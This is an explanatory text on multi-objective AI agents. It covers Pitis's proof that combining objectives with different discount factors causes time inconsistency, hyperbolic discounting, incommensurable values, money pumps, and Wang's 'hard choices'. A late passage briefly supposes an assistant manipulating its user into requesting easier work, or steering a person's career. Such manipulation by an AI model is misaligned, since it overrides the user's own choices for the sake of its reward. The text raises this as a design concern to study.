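A designer who scores each objective separately can also discount each one at its own rate. This can be useful because a household robot may work for a couple, Alice and Bob, who aren't equally patient, and even one person may be patient about some things and impatient about others. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how using separate rates can go wrong, using the example of an agent that either works or plays each day.

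A day of play pays 0.5 and a day of work pays 0.3. The pleasure of play is mostly immediate, so its discount factor is 0.5 per day. The benefits of work come later in any case, so work tomorrow is worth nearly as much as work today, and its discount factor is 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted returns:

| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
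| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27, so it intends to work. But the next day, play is worth 0.5 again and work is worth 0.3, so the agent plays and puts off work. It does this every day and ends up with a return of 1.00, the lowest in the table.

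The agent changes its plans only because it adds these objectives together. Each objective has an ordinary exponential discount, so an agent with just one of them would never change its plans.

### Why the discount factors must be equal

Pitis proves that, under some plausible conditions, no other way of combining the objectives avoids the problem. Each objective's ranking of plans, and the combined ranking, must satisfy the expected-utility axioms and be time-consistent. If two plans score the same on every objective, the combined ranking must also rank them equally (Pareto indifference). The method must work for any set of objectives, and each objective must make some difference to the result. These conditions can all hold only if the objectives have the same discount factor.

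The proof relies on Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums. If the individual rankings and the combined ranking satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and Pareto indifference holds, then the overall value of a plan is

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

where V₁, V₂ and so on are its values on each objective, and the constant c and the weights are the same in every situation. The reasoning is roughly as follows. Pareto indifference means that the overall value can depend only on the individual values. If we toss a coin to choose between two plans, the value on each objective is the average of the two plans' values, and the expected-utility axioms require the overall value to be an average as well. A function that always turns averages into averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

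Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and under Pareto indifference alone they can be negative. Pitis chose this weak condition so that a group could rank plans against the wishes of a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent. The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. If Alice and Bob disagree about how likely a fire is, the robot has to evaluate both their interests using one estimate, such as its own.

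The work-and-play example shows why fixed weights force the discount factors to be equal. Consider three futures that could start tomorrow:

| Future | Value for play | Value for work |
|---|---|---|
| A: play once, then always work | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| B: 50% chance of always playing, 50% chance of always working | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C: 10% chance of always playing, 90% chance of always working | 0.1 | 2.7 |

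A and B have the same value for play and differ by 1.2 for work. Adding the same day before both futures leaves their values for play equal and shrinks the difference for work to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The overall difference is a fixed multiple of the difference for work, so the agent as a whole must have a discount factor of 0.9. But A and C have the same value for work and differ by 0.4 for play, and one day's delay halves that difference. By the same reasoning, the agent as a whole must have a discount factor of 0.5, which contradicts the first result.

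Discounts that vary between states solved the problem of the cliff paths, but they don't help here. The theorem already allows them, and the objectives would still need to share a discount at every step. Pitis argues that the result also applies, for practical purposes, to agents that choose at random but favour options with higher utility, as language models do when they pick their next token.

A designer could avoid the conflict by imposing one discount factor on every objective. Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" rate of time preference but leaves the question open. Someone who rejects pure time preference might answer that the rate is zero. A zero rate would be easier to defend for the robot's effects on strangers than for Alice's choices about her own life.

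Designers already use different discount factors together, sometimes with good results. Fedus and colleagues cite 2018 work by Burda and colleagues on hard-to-explore Atari games, which used one discount factor for the game's own rewards and another for a bonus that encouraged exploration. Yeo and colleagues' language model did best when correctness and repetition had different discount factors. The theorem shows that a conflict is possible, but not how often one arises or how much return the agent loses as a result. In the work-and-play example, the agent loses two-thirds of the available return because the objectives compete for every day. Objectives that rarely compete may cause little trouble. Pitis lists measuring this loss as future work.

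### An agent that remembers its earlier weights

The agent can keep to its plan if it lets the weights change over time. After each step, it updates the weight of every objective:

new weight = old weight × γᵢ / γ

where γᵢ is the objective's own discount factor and γ is the discount factor of the agent as a whole. Suppose both weights start at 1 and γ is 0.9. After one day, work still has a weight of 1, but play has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Another day of play is now worth only 0.28, less than the 0.3 for a day of work. Playing again and then working for ever would be worth 2.98, while starting work at once is worth 3.00. The agent therefore works, and it never plays again because the weight of play keeps falling. It has carried out the plan worth 3.20.

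The combined reward is no longer Markov, because the reward for play depends on what came before. As with the cleaning cloths, a designer can fix this by adding information about the past to the agent's state. A full record of the past would be enormous, but Pitis's method needs only one extra number per objective. In this example, the number of days that have passed is enough.

The theory determines how the weights change relative to each other, but not γ. Pitis suggests using the highest of the individual discount factors or rescaling the weights so they always add up to 1, and warns against accepting a convention just because it seems to work. The choice of γ doesn't affect which plan looks best at any given moment, because it multiplies all the weights by the same amount.

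### Who decides for later generations?

The updated weights increasingly favour the most patient objective. After ten days, the weight of play is only 0.003, so a day of play would have to yield more than 107, instead of 0.5, to be worth taking. This may be fine for a person who wants to stick to their own plan, but it is harder to accept if the play objective represents Alice and the work objective represents Bob. At the start, Alice cares little about what happens in ten days, so she loses little by agreeing. Ten days later, she cares about the present as much as ever, but the robot gives her objective almost no weight.

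When the decision-makers are different generations, the rule lets the first generation decide for all the others, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. Giving every generation a positive weight doesn't help much if there is no last generation. Pitis points out that, as long as well-being is bounded, some finite number of early generations still determines the decision. The weights have a finite total, so all the generations after a certain point together have too little weight to change it.

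A designer could instead ignore the order of events and choose a policy with the highest average value over all days. In the example, working forever meets this criterion and is worth 3.00 to the decision-maker on each day. But if the agent plays on the first day only, the plan is worth 3.20 to the first decision-maker and still 3.00 to every later one. The average over endless days is still 3.00, so the criterion doesn't favor the second plan, which violates the Pareto principle.

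Pitis proposes two compromises, both based on the fact that a decision-maker who discounts the future gains little from controlling the distant future. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 days, the first decision-maker already has 3.09 whatever happens afterwards, which is more than from always working. A designer could therefore reset the weights every N days, so that each period has its own plan and the agent plays on one day in every N.

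The other compromise, which he calls historical discounting, makes the change gradual:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ / γ) + (1 − η) × weight the current generation would choose

If η = 1, the first decision-maker stays in control forever, while if η = 0, every day starts afresh and the agent procrastinates. With η = 0.95 and γ = 0.9, the agent plays once and then works, but the weight of play settles at about 0.11 instead of falling to zero, so a day of play with a reward of 3 would still be worth taking.

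Pitis also calculates what happens when preferences change. Over the first ten days, the agent gradually stops valuing everyday play and comes to value one day off in ten, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then one day in ten | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then one day in ten | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays one day in ten | 3.105 |
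| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays one day in ten | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the first decision-maker gives up only 0.002, and later ones get their days off. This trade-off looks very good because the first decision-maker is impatient. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 50 days away has a weight of 0.005. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would have a weight of 0.95, and the first decision-maker could lose a great deal by giving up control after 50 days. Historical discounting is also not strictly time consistent, since the agent's weights drift away from those behind its original plan.

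### Averages of exponential curves

Averaging exponential discount curves with different rates causes the same problem, because the average isn't exponential. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) showed that only exponential curves keep plans consistent.

Suppose Alice and Bob have yearly discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and decide jointly by averaging their weights. Their joint weights are 1 for a reward now and 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43 for rewards after one, two and three years. The weight falls by 30 per cent in the first year, 24 per cent in the second and 19 per cent in the third. Together they would therefore take 10 now over 14 in a year, since the 14 is worth only 9.8 today. But they would choose 14 in three years (worth 5.98 today) over 10 in two years (worth 5.30), and then switch to the 10 once the two years had passed. On her own, Alice would take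 the 10 in both cases, and Bob would wait in both. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved more generally that when members of a group discount differently, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes is time-inconsistent unless it follows one member.

Strotz considered two ways for a person to deal with such a conflict. They can bind themselves in advance, or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. The remembered weights in Pitis's method bind the agent. Foresight alone doesn't help the agent that chooses between working and playing. If today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's, playing today is worth 0.2 more than working, even if the agent knows it will play again tomorrow.

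Averaging over an unknown risk has the same effect. Sozou's exponential distribution of hazard rates gives the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), and other beliefs about the risk give other curves. For example, Fedus and colleagues show that if every hazard rate between 0 and k is equally likely, the weight at delay t is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

An agent that is uncertain about risk has a good reason to shift its weights. Suppose it is equally likely to be in a dangerous environment, where it survives each step with probability 0.5, or in a safer one, where it survives with probability 0.9. If it survives a step, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.5/0.9, and Pitis's update does the same to the weight of play. The shift is justified here because survival is evidence that the environment is the safer one. When Alice and Bob just have different tastes, the robot learns nothing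 by surviving another day, so we need another reason to let Alice's weight fall.

Martin Weitzman applied similar reasoning to the discount rates that governments use. Suppose the right rate is either 1 per cent or 7 per cent a year, each with probability one half. With continuous compounding, a benefit of 100 received in a century is worth 36.8 today at 1 per cent and 0.09 at 7 per cent, for an average of 18.4. Discounting at the average rate of 4 per cent would give only 1.8. The constant rate that gives 18.4 is about 1.7 per cent. The equivalent rate is 3.6 per cent over ten years and approaches 1 per cent over very long periods, because almost all of the average then comes from the lower rate.

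This result depends on averaging present values. If we instead averaged what 100 invested today would grow to, the higher rate would dominate and the effective rate over a century would be 6.3 per cent. The case for a falling rate therefore needs a reason to average present values. If the two rates reflect uncertainty about the economy, a planner can revise the rate as evidence comes in without being inconsistent. But if they are the views of two experts who will never agree, a planner who averages them again every year has the same problem as Alice and Bob.

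Some economists deny that a sensible agent has to be time-consistent. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that someone who looks ahead should care about their overall well-being in each future period, not just its momentary pleasures. Tomorrow's well-being already includes concern for the days after it, so later pleasures count more than once. Suppose someone gives tomorrow's well-being a weight of 0.4, the next day's 0.4², and so on. Pleasures then get a weight of 1 today, followed by 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256, a fall of 60 per cent on the first day and 20 per cent on each later day. This person is time-inconsistent even though they have only one objective. If Galperti and Strulovici are right, Pitis's theorem requires time consistency that even a single forward-looking person may reasonably lack. Even if such preferences are reasonable, an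 agent that keeps postponing its work and never does it still has a problem.

### Learning with many discount factors at once

A hyperbola is an average of exponential curves, so an agent can approximate hyperbolic values by learning ordinary values for many discount factors and taking a weighted sum. Fedus and colleagues built such agents in 2019. Each used a single neural network with one small output layer per discount factor, so the extra computation was modest.

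They first tested the idea in a small environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends with a reward of i. In each test episode, the agent faces a constant hazard rate, which determines its risk of dying at each step. The rate is drawn anew for each episode from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent can't observe it. Under these conditions, the 100-step path, which has a reward of 10, would be worth 1.67 on average, but an agent with γ = 0.975 would value it at 0.80.

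Agents with the correct hyperbolic curve estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002. Agents with a single discount factor had errors of at least 0.566, even though γ = 0.975 was enough to pick the best path. The hyperbolic agents' error rose to 0.493 when k was twice the true value and to 0.814 when it was half. When the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic curve was only slightly more accurate than γ = 0.975, with an error of 0.235 compared to 0.266. The agent makes just one decision in this environment, so these tests can't show whether it would abandon a plan halfway.

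Fedus and colleagues added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, a strong agent based on Q-learning, and its scores improved on 14 of 19 randomly chosen Atari games. They then trained another version that learned values for many discount factors but chose its actions using only one, and it did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to have come from learning about several time scales, which gave the network more to learn from, rather than from choosing actions with hyperbolic discounting.

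An agent that learns values for many discount factors but acts on only one has a single exponential objective, so it gets the benefit for learning without the conflict between plans. But the comparison used only three training runs per game, so it could have missed a small difference between the two versions. Atari games also lack the large, hidden variation in risk for which hyperbolic discounting should help most.

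### Dopamine neurons with different time scales

Animals' brains may also learn with many discount factors. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modelled an animal as a collection of "micro-agents", each with its own exponential discount factor. The animal as a whole discounted hyperbolically. The model's prediction errors, which measure how much better or worse things turn out than expected, also resembled the signals researchers had recorded from dopamine neurons in standard reward experiments.

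If different dopamine neurons use different discount factors, their responses to a cue should fall at different rates as the reward it predicts gets further away. Recordings from several species match this prediction. A 2020 study of monkeys, *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons*, describes one neuron deep in the midbrain whose activity was best fit by a discount factor of 0.66, and another closer to the surface that responded as if only the immediate reward counted. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) found that dopamine signals tracked rewards over different time horizons in three regions of the striatum, a brain area involved in learning and choosing actions. The signals became faster from the ventral to the dorsomedial to the dorsolateral region.

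A 2025 study in *Nature* by Paul Masset and colleagues measured the discounting of individual neurons in mice performing two tasks. *Understanding Dopamine Neurons on Multiple Timescales*, from Harvard MCB, where part of the team worked, reports that each neuron discounted exponentially at a fixed rate, but the rates differed between neurons. Researchers had previously thought this variation was noise. Alexandre Pouget's group in Geneva developed the mathematical model. According to the AlphaGalileo press release *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated*, the Harvard researchers then applied it to their recordings. This makes the good fit more convincing than if they had designed the model around the data. Joseph Paton's group in Lisbon ran its own experiments and reached the same main conclusions.

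Masset and colleagues also trained artificial agents with several discount factors. These agents solved complex tasks more efficiently than agents with one, especially when the link between actions and rewards changed over time. Like the Atari results, this suggests that several time scales are useful for learning.

The recordings are weaker evidence about why animals discount hyperbolically. They show that neurons discount at different rates, which could average to a hyperbolic curve, but not that the brain averages them when it makes a choice. An animal could instead give more weight to neurons that discount steeply when its surroundings are unpredictable, and to neurons that discount gradually when they are stable. No single curve would then describe its choices. Harvard MCB lists how the brain adjusts its time scales to uncertainty as one of the team's next research questions.

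## Can one number rank goods that have no common measure?

Whether an agent's weights are fixed or change over time, at any given moment they set an exchange rate between its objectives. It is hard to say what that rate should be when the goods differ in kind, such as a spotless house and company for a lonely father. People who doubt that one number can cover such goods may be making any of these claims:

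- The goods are incommensurable, which means that they have no common unit of measure.
- Some options are unranked, which means that neither of the two is better and they aren't equally good.
- One good has absolute priority, so no amount of the other makes up for losing any of it.

These claims are easy to confuse because philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for all of them. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends keeping the word for goods without a common unit and points out that we can often rank such goods anyway.

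### Apples and oranges

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a shopper who chooses between bundles of fruit. The shopper prefers 3 apples and 4 oranges to 5 apples and 2 oranges, and likes 1 apple and 7 oranges exactly as much as the first bundle. One score that fits these preferences is

(apples + 3) × (oranges + 2)

which gives the three bundles 36, 32 and 36. The square of this score would fit equally well, because only the order of the numbers means anything. If the shopper also ranks gambles between bundles in line with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, we can say how much better one bundle is than another. But that unit comes from the shopper's attitude to gambles, and apples and oranges still have nothing in common that it measures.

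Another shopper might be unable to rank 3 apples and 4 oranges against 1 apple and 7 oranges. The fruit is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the shoppers' preferences. A shopper may therefore be able or unable to rank options when the goods have no common unit.

### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that some options are unranked takes a case where neither option seems better and improves one of them slightly. In a famous example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student has to choose between joining the Free French forces to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Suppose he knows exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him. The argument then goes as follows:

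1. Neither joining nor staying is better than the other.
2. Joining and contributing slightly more, say one extra day of useful service, is better than just joining.
3. Joining with the extra day still isn't better than staying.
4. If joining and staying were equally good, anything better than joining would also be better than staying.
5. Joining and staying are therefore not equally good, so they are unranked.

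No score can reproduce these judgements. If joining and staying both score 50, then joining with the extra day scores more than 50 and ranks above staying, which contradicts the third step. If their scores differ, one option ranks above the other, which contradicts the first step.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version of the argument, stated in terms of preferences, to R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The argument is valid if "better" and "equally good" behave in the usual way, so the debate is mostly about whether the first and third steps are true and what follows if they are.

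### Four explanations of the student's choice

Joseph Raz accepts the argument and gives the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career still wouldn't be better than the musical one. He thinks the two careers are incomparable and the person has good reasons for choosing either. If he is right, any single score misdescribes the options, because it must rank one above the other or make them equal. An agent could still act sensibly by choosing any option that isn't worse than another available one.

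Chang thinks that such options can be comparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other, though they don't seem equally creative either. Her argument uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang argues that such a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. She calls their relation parity and considers it a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equally good. A single score can't represent parity, because given any two real numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. Włodek Rabinowicz suggests that two options are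 on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. A set of scores, one for each permissible ranking, could then represent parity.

John Broome explains such cases by vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, just as there is no definite answer to whether some people are bald. It would then be neither true nor false that joining is better than staying, and the first step of the argument would not be strictly true. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, makes the related point that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. On this account, several scores are acceptable ways of making a vague comparison precise, so a designer's choice among them is arbitrary but not mistaken.

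Other philosophers hold that one option is better, or that the options are equal, and we just don't know which. A correct score would then exist, and the designer would have to estimate it. The student knows exactly what will happen, but he could still not know how much each consequence matters.

The small-improvement argument doesn't show which explanation is right, because the student would hesitate the same way under all four. Only the ignorance explanation implies that there is a single correct score to find. Under the other three, a set of scores would describe his situation better.

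### When one good always comes first

Absolute priority ranks every pair of options. Suppose a householder always prefers the safer of two houses, and compares their cleanliness only when they are equally safe. Mathematicians call this ranking lexicographic, because dictionaries compare the second letters of two words only if the first letters match. But the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued score can represent such a ranking if both goods vary continuously.

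To see why, suppose there were such a score. At each level of safety, a clean house would score higher than a dirty one, leaving a gap between their scores. Any safer house, however dirty, would score higher than both, so the gaps for different levels of safety could not overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction. But, as in Basu and Mitra's theorem about endless futures, there would be more gaps than fractions, so the score can't exist.

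A computer can store only a limited number of safety levels, which seems to remove the problem. If safety comes in whole-number levels and cleanliness lies between 0 and 1, the score

2 × safety + cleanliness

ranks all certain outcomes correctly. It fails when there is risk. An agent that maximises the expected score would accept a 10 per cent chance of losing one level of safety, at an expected cost of 0.2, to turn a filthy house into a spotless one for a gain of 1. If each level of safety counted for a million instead of 2, the agent would still accept any risk below one in a million.

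Most people would accept such a risk too, and few priorities seem absolute on close inspection. Chang imagines an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but stops after 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. The doctor hasn't misjudged the value of life. Some philosophers therefore think that one good can outrank any amount of another only above some threshold. A single number can express such a priority if the lesser good's contribution has a ceiling. For example, if cleanliness can add at most 1 to the score, then an improvement in safety worth 2 outweighs any amount of cleanliness.

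### The money pump

The main defence of completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can end up worse off through a series of choices that each seem permissible. Suppose a clarinettist can't rank her job against a job in law. She swaps the clarinet job for the law job, which is allowed because the law job isn't worse. She then swaps the law job for her old clarinet job with $100 less pay, which is also allowed because a small pay cut doesn't make the two careers comparable. She now has a job she likes less than the one she started with. If someone offers to restore her old pay for a fee of $50, she should accept, and the cycle can start again.

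Nothing forces her to make these swaps. If she knows what is coming, she can refuse the first one, because it might lead to a worse clarinet job and can't lead to anything she prefers to the job she has. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this kind of caution, then constructs a case in which the caution itself costs money. In terms of the clarinettist, she knows in advance that she will receive these offers:

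| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clarinet job, $100 less pay | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Clarinet job, $200 less pay | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Law job, full pay | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Law job, $100 less pay | Clarinet job, full pay |

She reasons backwards from the end. At the fourth offer she might take the reduced law job, since she can't rank it against the clarinet job. To be safe, she would therefore take the law job at full pay at the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between that job and the clarinet job with a $200 cut, and she might take either. To avoid the risk of losing $200, she accepts the first offer and loses $100. Yet she could have kept the clarinet job at full pay by refusing every offer.

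This reasoning assumes that only the options still available should affect a choice, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. He proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier.

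The rule blocks both schemes. In the first, the clarinettist has given up her job at full pay, so she won't later accept it with a pay cut. In the second, she won't take the law job at reduced pay at the fourth offer after turning it down at full pay. She knows she would keep the clarinet job if she got that far, so she has no reason to give up $100 at the start. The rule never makes her choose something she likes less than another option she still has.

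Gustafsson replies that an option she can no longer have is a sunk cost and should make no difference. The rule also has practical drawbacks. The agent must remember what it has turned down, so its designer would have to add this to its state, as with the robot that had to remember which cloth it last used. Two agents with the same preferences and options may also choose differently because of their histories. Once the clarinettist has given up her job for the law job, she will refuse any clarinet job worse than her old one, as if she preferred law to all of them. The order in which offers arrive can therefore determine how she makes trade-offs that her preferences don't settle.

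An unexpected event can also leave no option that the rule permits. If the law firm closes and the only job left is the clarinet job with lower pay, the rule forbids both that job and unemployment, which is worse still. The rule needs an exception for such cases. Broome is more permissive and thinks people can change their minds and end up worse off without being irrational, as long as they disown their earlier choice.

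These drawbacks seem acceptable for an agent that can keep a record of its decisions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude from Thornley's rule and Sami Petersen's formal version of it that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. This depends on rejecting decision-tree separability, which remains disputed. But if a simple memory is enough to prevent the loss, the money pump gives a designer less reason to insist on completeness.

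### Why weights and Pareto fronts miss hard choices

Even if an agent may have gaps in its preferences, a single score makes every pair of options either ranked or equal. Wang calls a choice between unranked options a hard choice and argues that current AI agents can't identify one. A self-driving car, for example, may score each path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort and progress and take the path with the best score. Its engineers tune the weights until the car drives reliably, and no one claims that the weights are a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk.

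A designer could keep the objectives separate and compute the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The front doesn't identify hard choices either. If eating cake were one of the objectives, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both be on the front, but the choice between them is easy. The bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and the bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges are also both on the front, whether the shopper likes them equally or can't rank them.

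Wang illustrates the Pareto front with a study of liver transplants. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating livers and recorded the number of deaths, the differences in access between regions and the distances the organs travelled. Their results show which rules are worse than others in every respect, but policymakers still have to choose among the rest.

An agent's hesitation isn't a reliable sign of a hard choice. If it gives two actions a 50 per cent probability each, the options may be unranked, but they may also be equal, or the agent may be uncertain about the facts. A language model can produce text that calls a choice hard and explains why, but Wang argues that the model is playing the role of a decision-maker by predicting text, not weighing objectives of its own.

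According to Wang, failing to identify hard choices causes three problems for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. The most important is the blockage problem. Even if all ethicists agreed on which values matter and were certain that no single set of weights was correct, a designer would still have to give the agent one set. The agent would then treat some choices as settled when the experts agreed that they weren't. This objection is good if some options can't be ranked, but much weaker if the chooser just doesn't know which option is better.

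The untrustworthiness problem is that we would be suspicious of a student who found the choice in Sartre's example easy, and may feel the same about a machine. This seems the weakest of the three problems. Wang admits that people have long been content to use ordinary software that can't find a choice hard, but thinks the problem matters more for AI agents because they are more general and less supervised.

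The unreliability problem concerns agents that learn from people's choices. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it only after thinking it over, and the data look the same in all three cases. Researchers could let people answer that two options are unranked, but Wang doubts that most respondents could reliably distinguish this from being indifferent or unsure. Repeated questions with small improvements might help more than Wang allows. A tiny discount on Lisbon should settle the choice for someone who likes both cities equally, but not for someone who can't rank them. If the discount doesn't settle it, we still wouldn't know whether the options are unranked for that person or the person is just unsure.

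### A jury of weightings

Wang proposes giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only when they all agree. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. With two models and some invented scores, it could work like this:

| Option | Value for money | Architecture | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
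|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Lisbon | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper | 8.5 | 4 | 6.25 | 6.7 |
| Lisbon, much cheaper | 9.5 | 4 | 6.75 | 7.3 |

The models rank Barcelona and Lisbon differently, so the agent classifies the choice as hard. They still rank the two cities differently after a small discount on Lisbon, as the small-improvement argument requires. With a large discount, both models rank Lisbon higher.

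The jury can also handle a puzzle about risk from the philosopher Caspar Hare. One ticket gives you Lisbon if a coin lands heads and Barcelona if it lands tails, with a free breakfast either way. Another gives you Barcelona for heads and Lisbon for tails, without breakfast. However the coin lands, the ticket with breakfast doesn't lead to a better holiday, because the two cities remain unranked even when one comes with breakfast. But both models give that ticket a higher expected score, because the tickets offer the same chance of each city and only one includes breakfast. The agent would therefore choose the ticket with breakfast, as Hare recommends.

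One weakness is that the jury can almost never rate two different options as equal. With two objectives and two different weightings, both models produce a tie only if the options have identical scores on each objective. The agent would therefore misclassify the shopper who likes two different bundles of fruit equally. The designer must also decide which weights are permissible, and a range from 0.5 to 0.6 may be no easier to justify than a single weight. Wang presents the proposal as a conceptual exploration, does not test it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model.

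An agent that identifies a hard choice can ask a person, pick at random or try to resolve the choice. Wang defines resolving a choice as coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning new facts. The student might resolve his choice by deciding what kind of person he wants to be. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a comparable way, since even systems that modify their own rewards follow rules that people designed.

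It isn't clear that we should want agents to settle such choices by changing their own objectives. Wang notes that an agent able to do so might adopt harmful objectives, and that its decisions could become harder to explain. The main argument in favour is that picking at random makes it harder to hold the agent accountable, but this matters only if AI agents can be accountable at all. Wang reaches no verdict. For a choice like Lisbon or Barcelona, a coin toss is good enough, and when more is at stake there is often time to ask a person.

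### Can the designer just choose the weights?

A practical designer might reply that the agent has to act, so it is better to choose weights openly than to worry about whether they are correct. Chang mentions that Aristotle denied that money could truly measure all values, but hinted that an agreed unit might be good enough in practice. The reply is convincing when decisions are urgent. A self-driving car can't stop to deliberate about every path, and Wang agrees that handing each hard choice to the driver would be dangerous. Other people can also inspect and criticise weights that the designer has written down.

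However, the need to act doesn't show that one option is better. If the student leaves to join the Free French, staying may still have been no worse. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that the small-improvement argument and two related ones need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

Stipulated weights also settle every similar case in the same way, not just the difficult one at hand. If joining and staying have the same score, one extra day of useful service decides between them. A transplant service that fixed an exchange rate between deaths and regional fairness would consistently favour some patients over others, even if a different rate would have been just as defensible.

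Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that an agent with complete preferences may try to settle questions that people have left open. It might steer someone towards a career because it scores highest, although the person hasn't formed a preference. They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards, then weighs those standards against each other where possible, and finally decides. The second stage may leave the options unranked, for example when someone must choose between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments which found that people's preferences are incomplete.

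Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't reject scores altogether. People are usually willing to make trade-offs within a narrow task, and a single score can work well there. For an assistant with many tasks, they suggest giving it complete preferences within each sequence of tasks but no ranking between different sequences. The assistant would then have no reason to manipulate its user into requesting easier work, which it might do if it added up its rewards across tasks. They also want AI systems to follow norms that suit their roles instead of trying to satisfy preferences. Wang objects that such norms can leave options unranked too. For example, a household robot with a norm to care for both the house and the householder's father has no rule for which to put first when it has time for only one.

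## What can be used instead of a single weighted sum?

Suppose the household robot has one day in which it can clean the house, keep the householder's father company, or do some of each. Switching between the two wastes time, so a mixed day earns less than half of a full day's score on each objective:

| Policy | Cleanliness | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all day | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the father company all day | 0 | 10 |
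| Mixed day | 4 | 4 |

Many householders would choose the mixed day, but no weighted sum ranks it first. When the weights add up to 1, the mixed day always scores 4, and one of the full days always scores at least 5. On a graph of the two scores, the mixed day's point (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the full days' points, (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the mixed day scored 6 and 6, its point would lie above the line, and it would rank first under equal weights.

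A defender of weighted sums can reply that the robot should toss a coin each morning and spend the whole day on one objective. It would then average 5 on each, which is more than the mixed day scores on either. This is a good reply if the householder cares about averages over many days, but it fails if every day has to be balanced, because each day either the house stays dirty or the father is alone. If the householder values each day by its lower score, every coin-toss day is worth 0 and the mixed day is worth 4.

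This preference satisfies the independence axiom, unlike judging policies by the lower of two *expected* returns. The householder can use each day's lower total as its utility and then average those utilities, which is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

### Choosing a policy after training

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step, one for each objective, so its return is a list too. As Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can learn a single best policy if the designer knows how people value each combination of returns and expects this not to change. Otherwise, it can learn a set of policies, and someone can pick one when the agent is in use.

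In the example, the robot would learn all three policies, and the householder would make the trade-off by choosing one each morning. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent, developed by Hadassah Harland and colleagues, that chooses the policy itself. It watches how a person reacts to each action. If they seem displeased, it apologises, updates its estimate of their preferences and switches to a policy that fits those preferences better.

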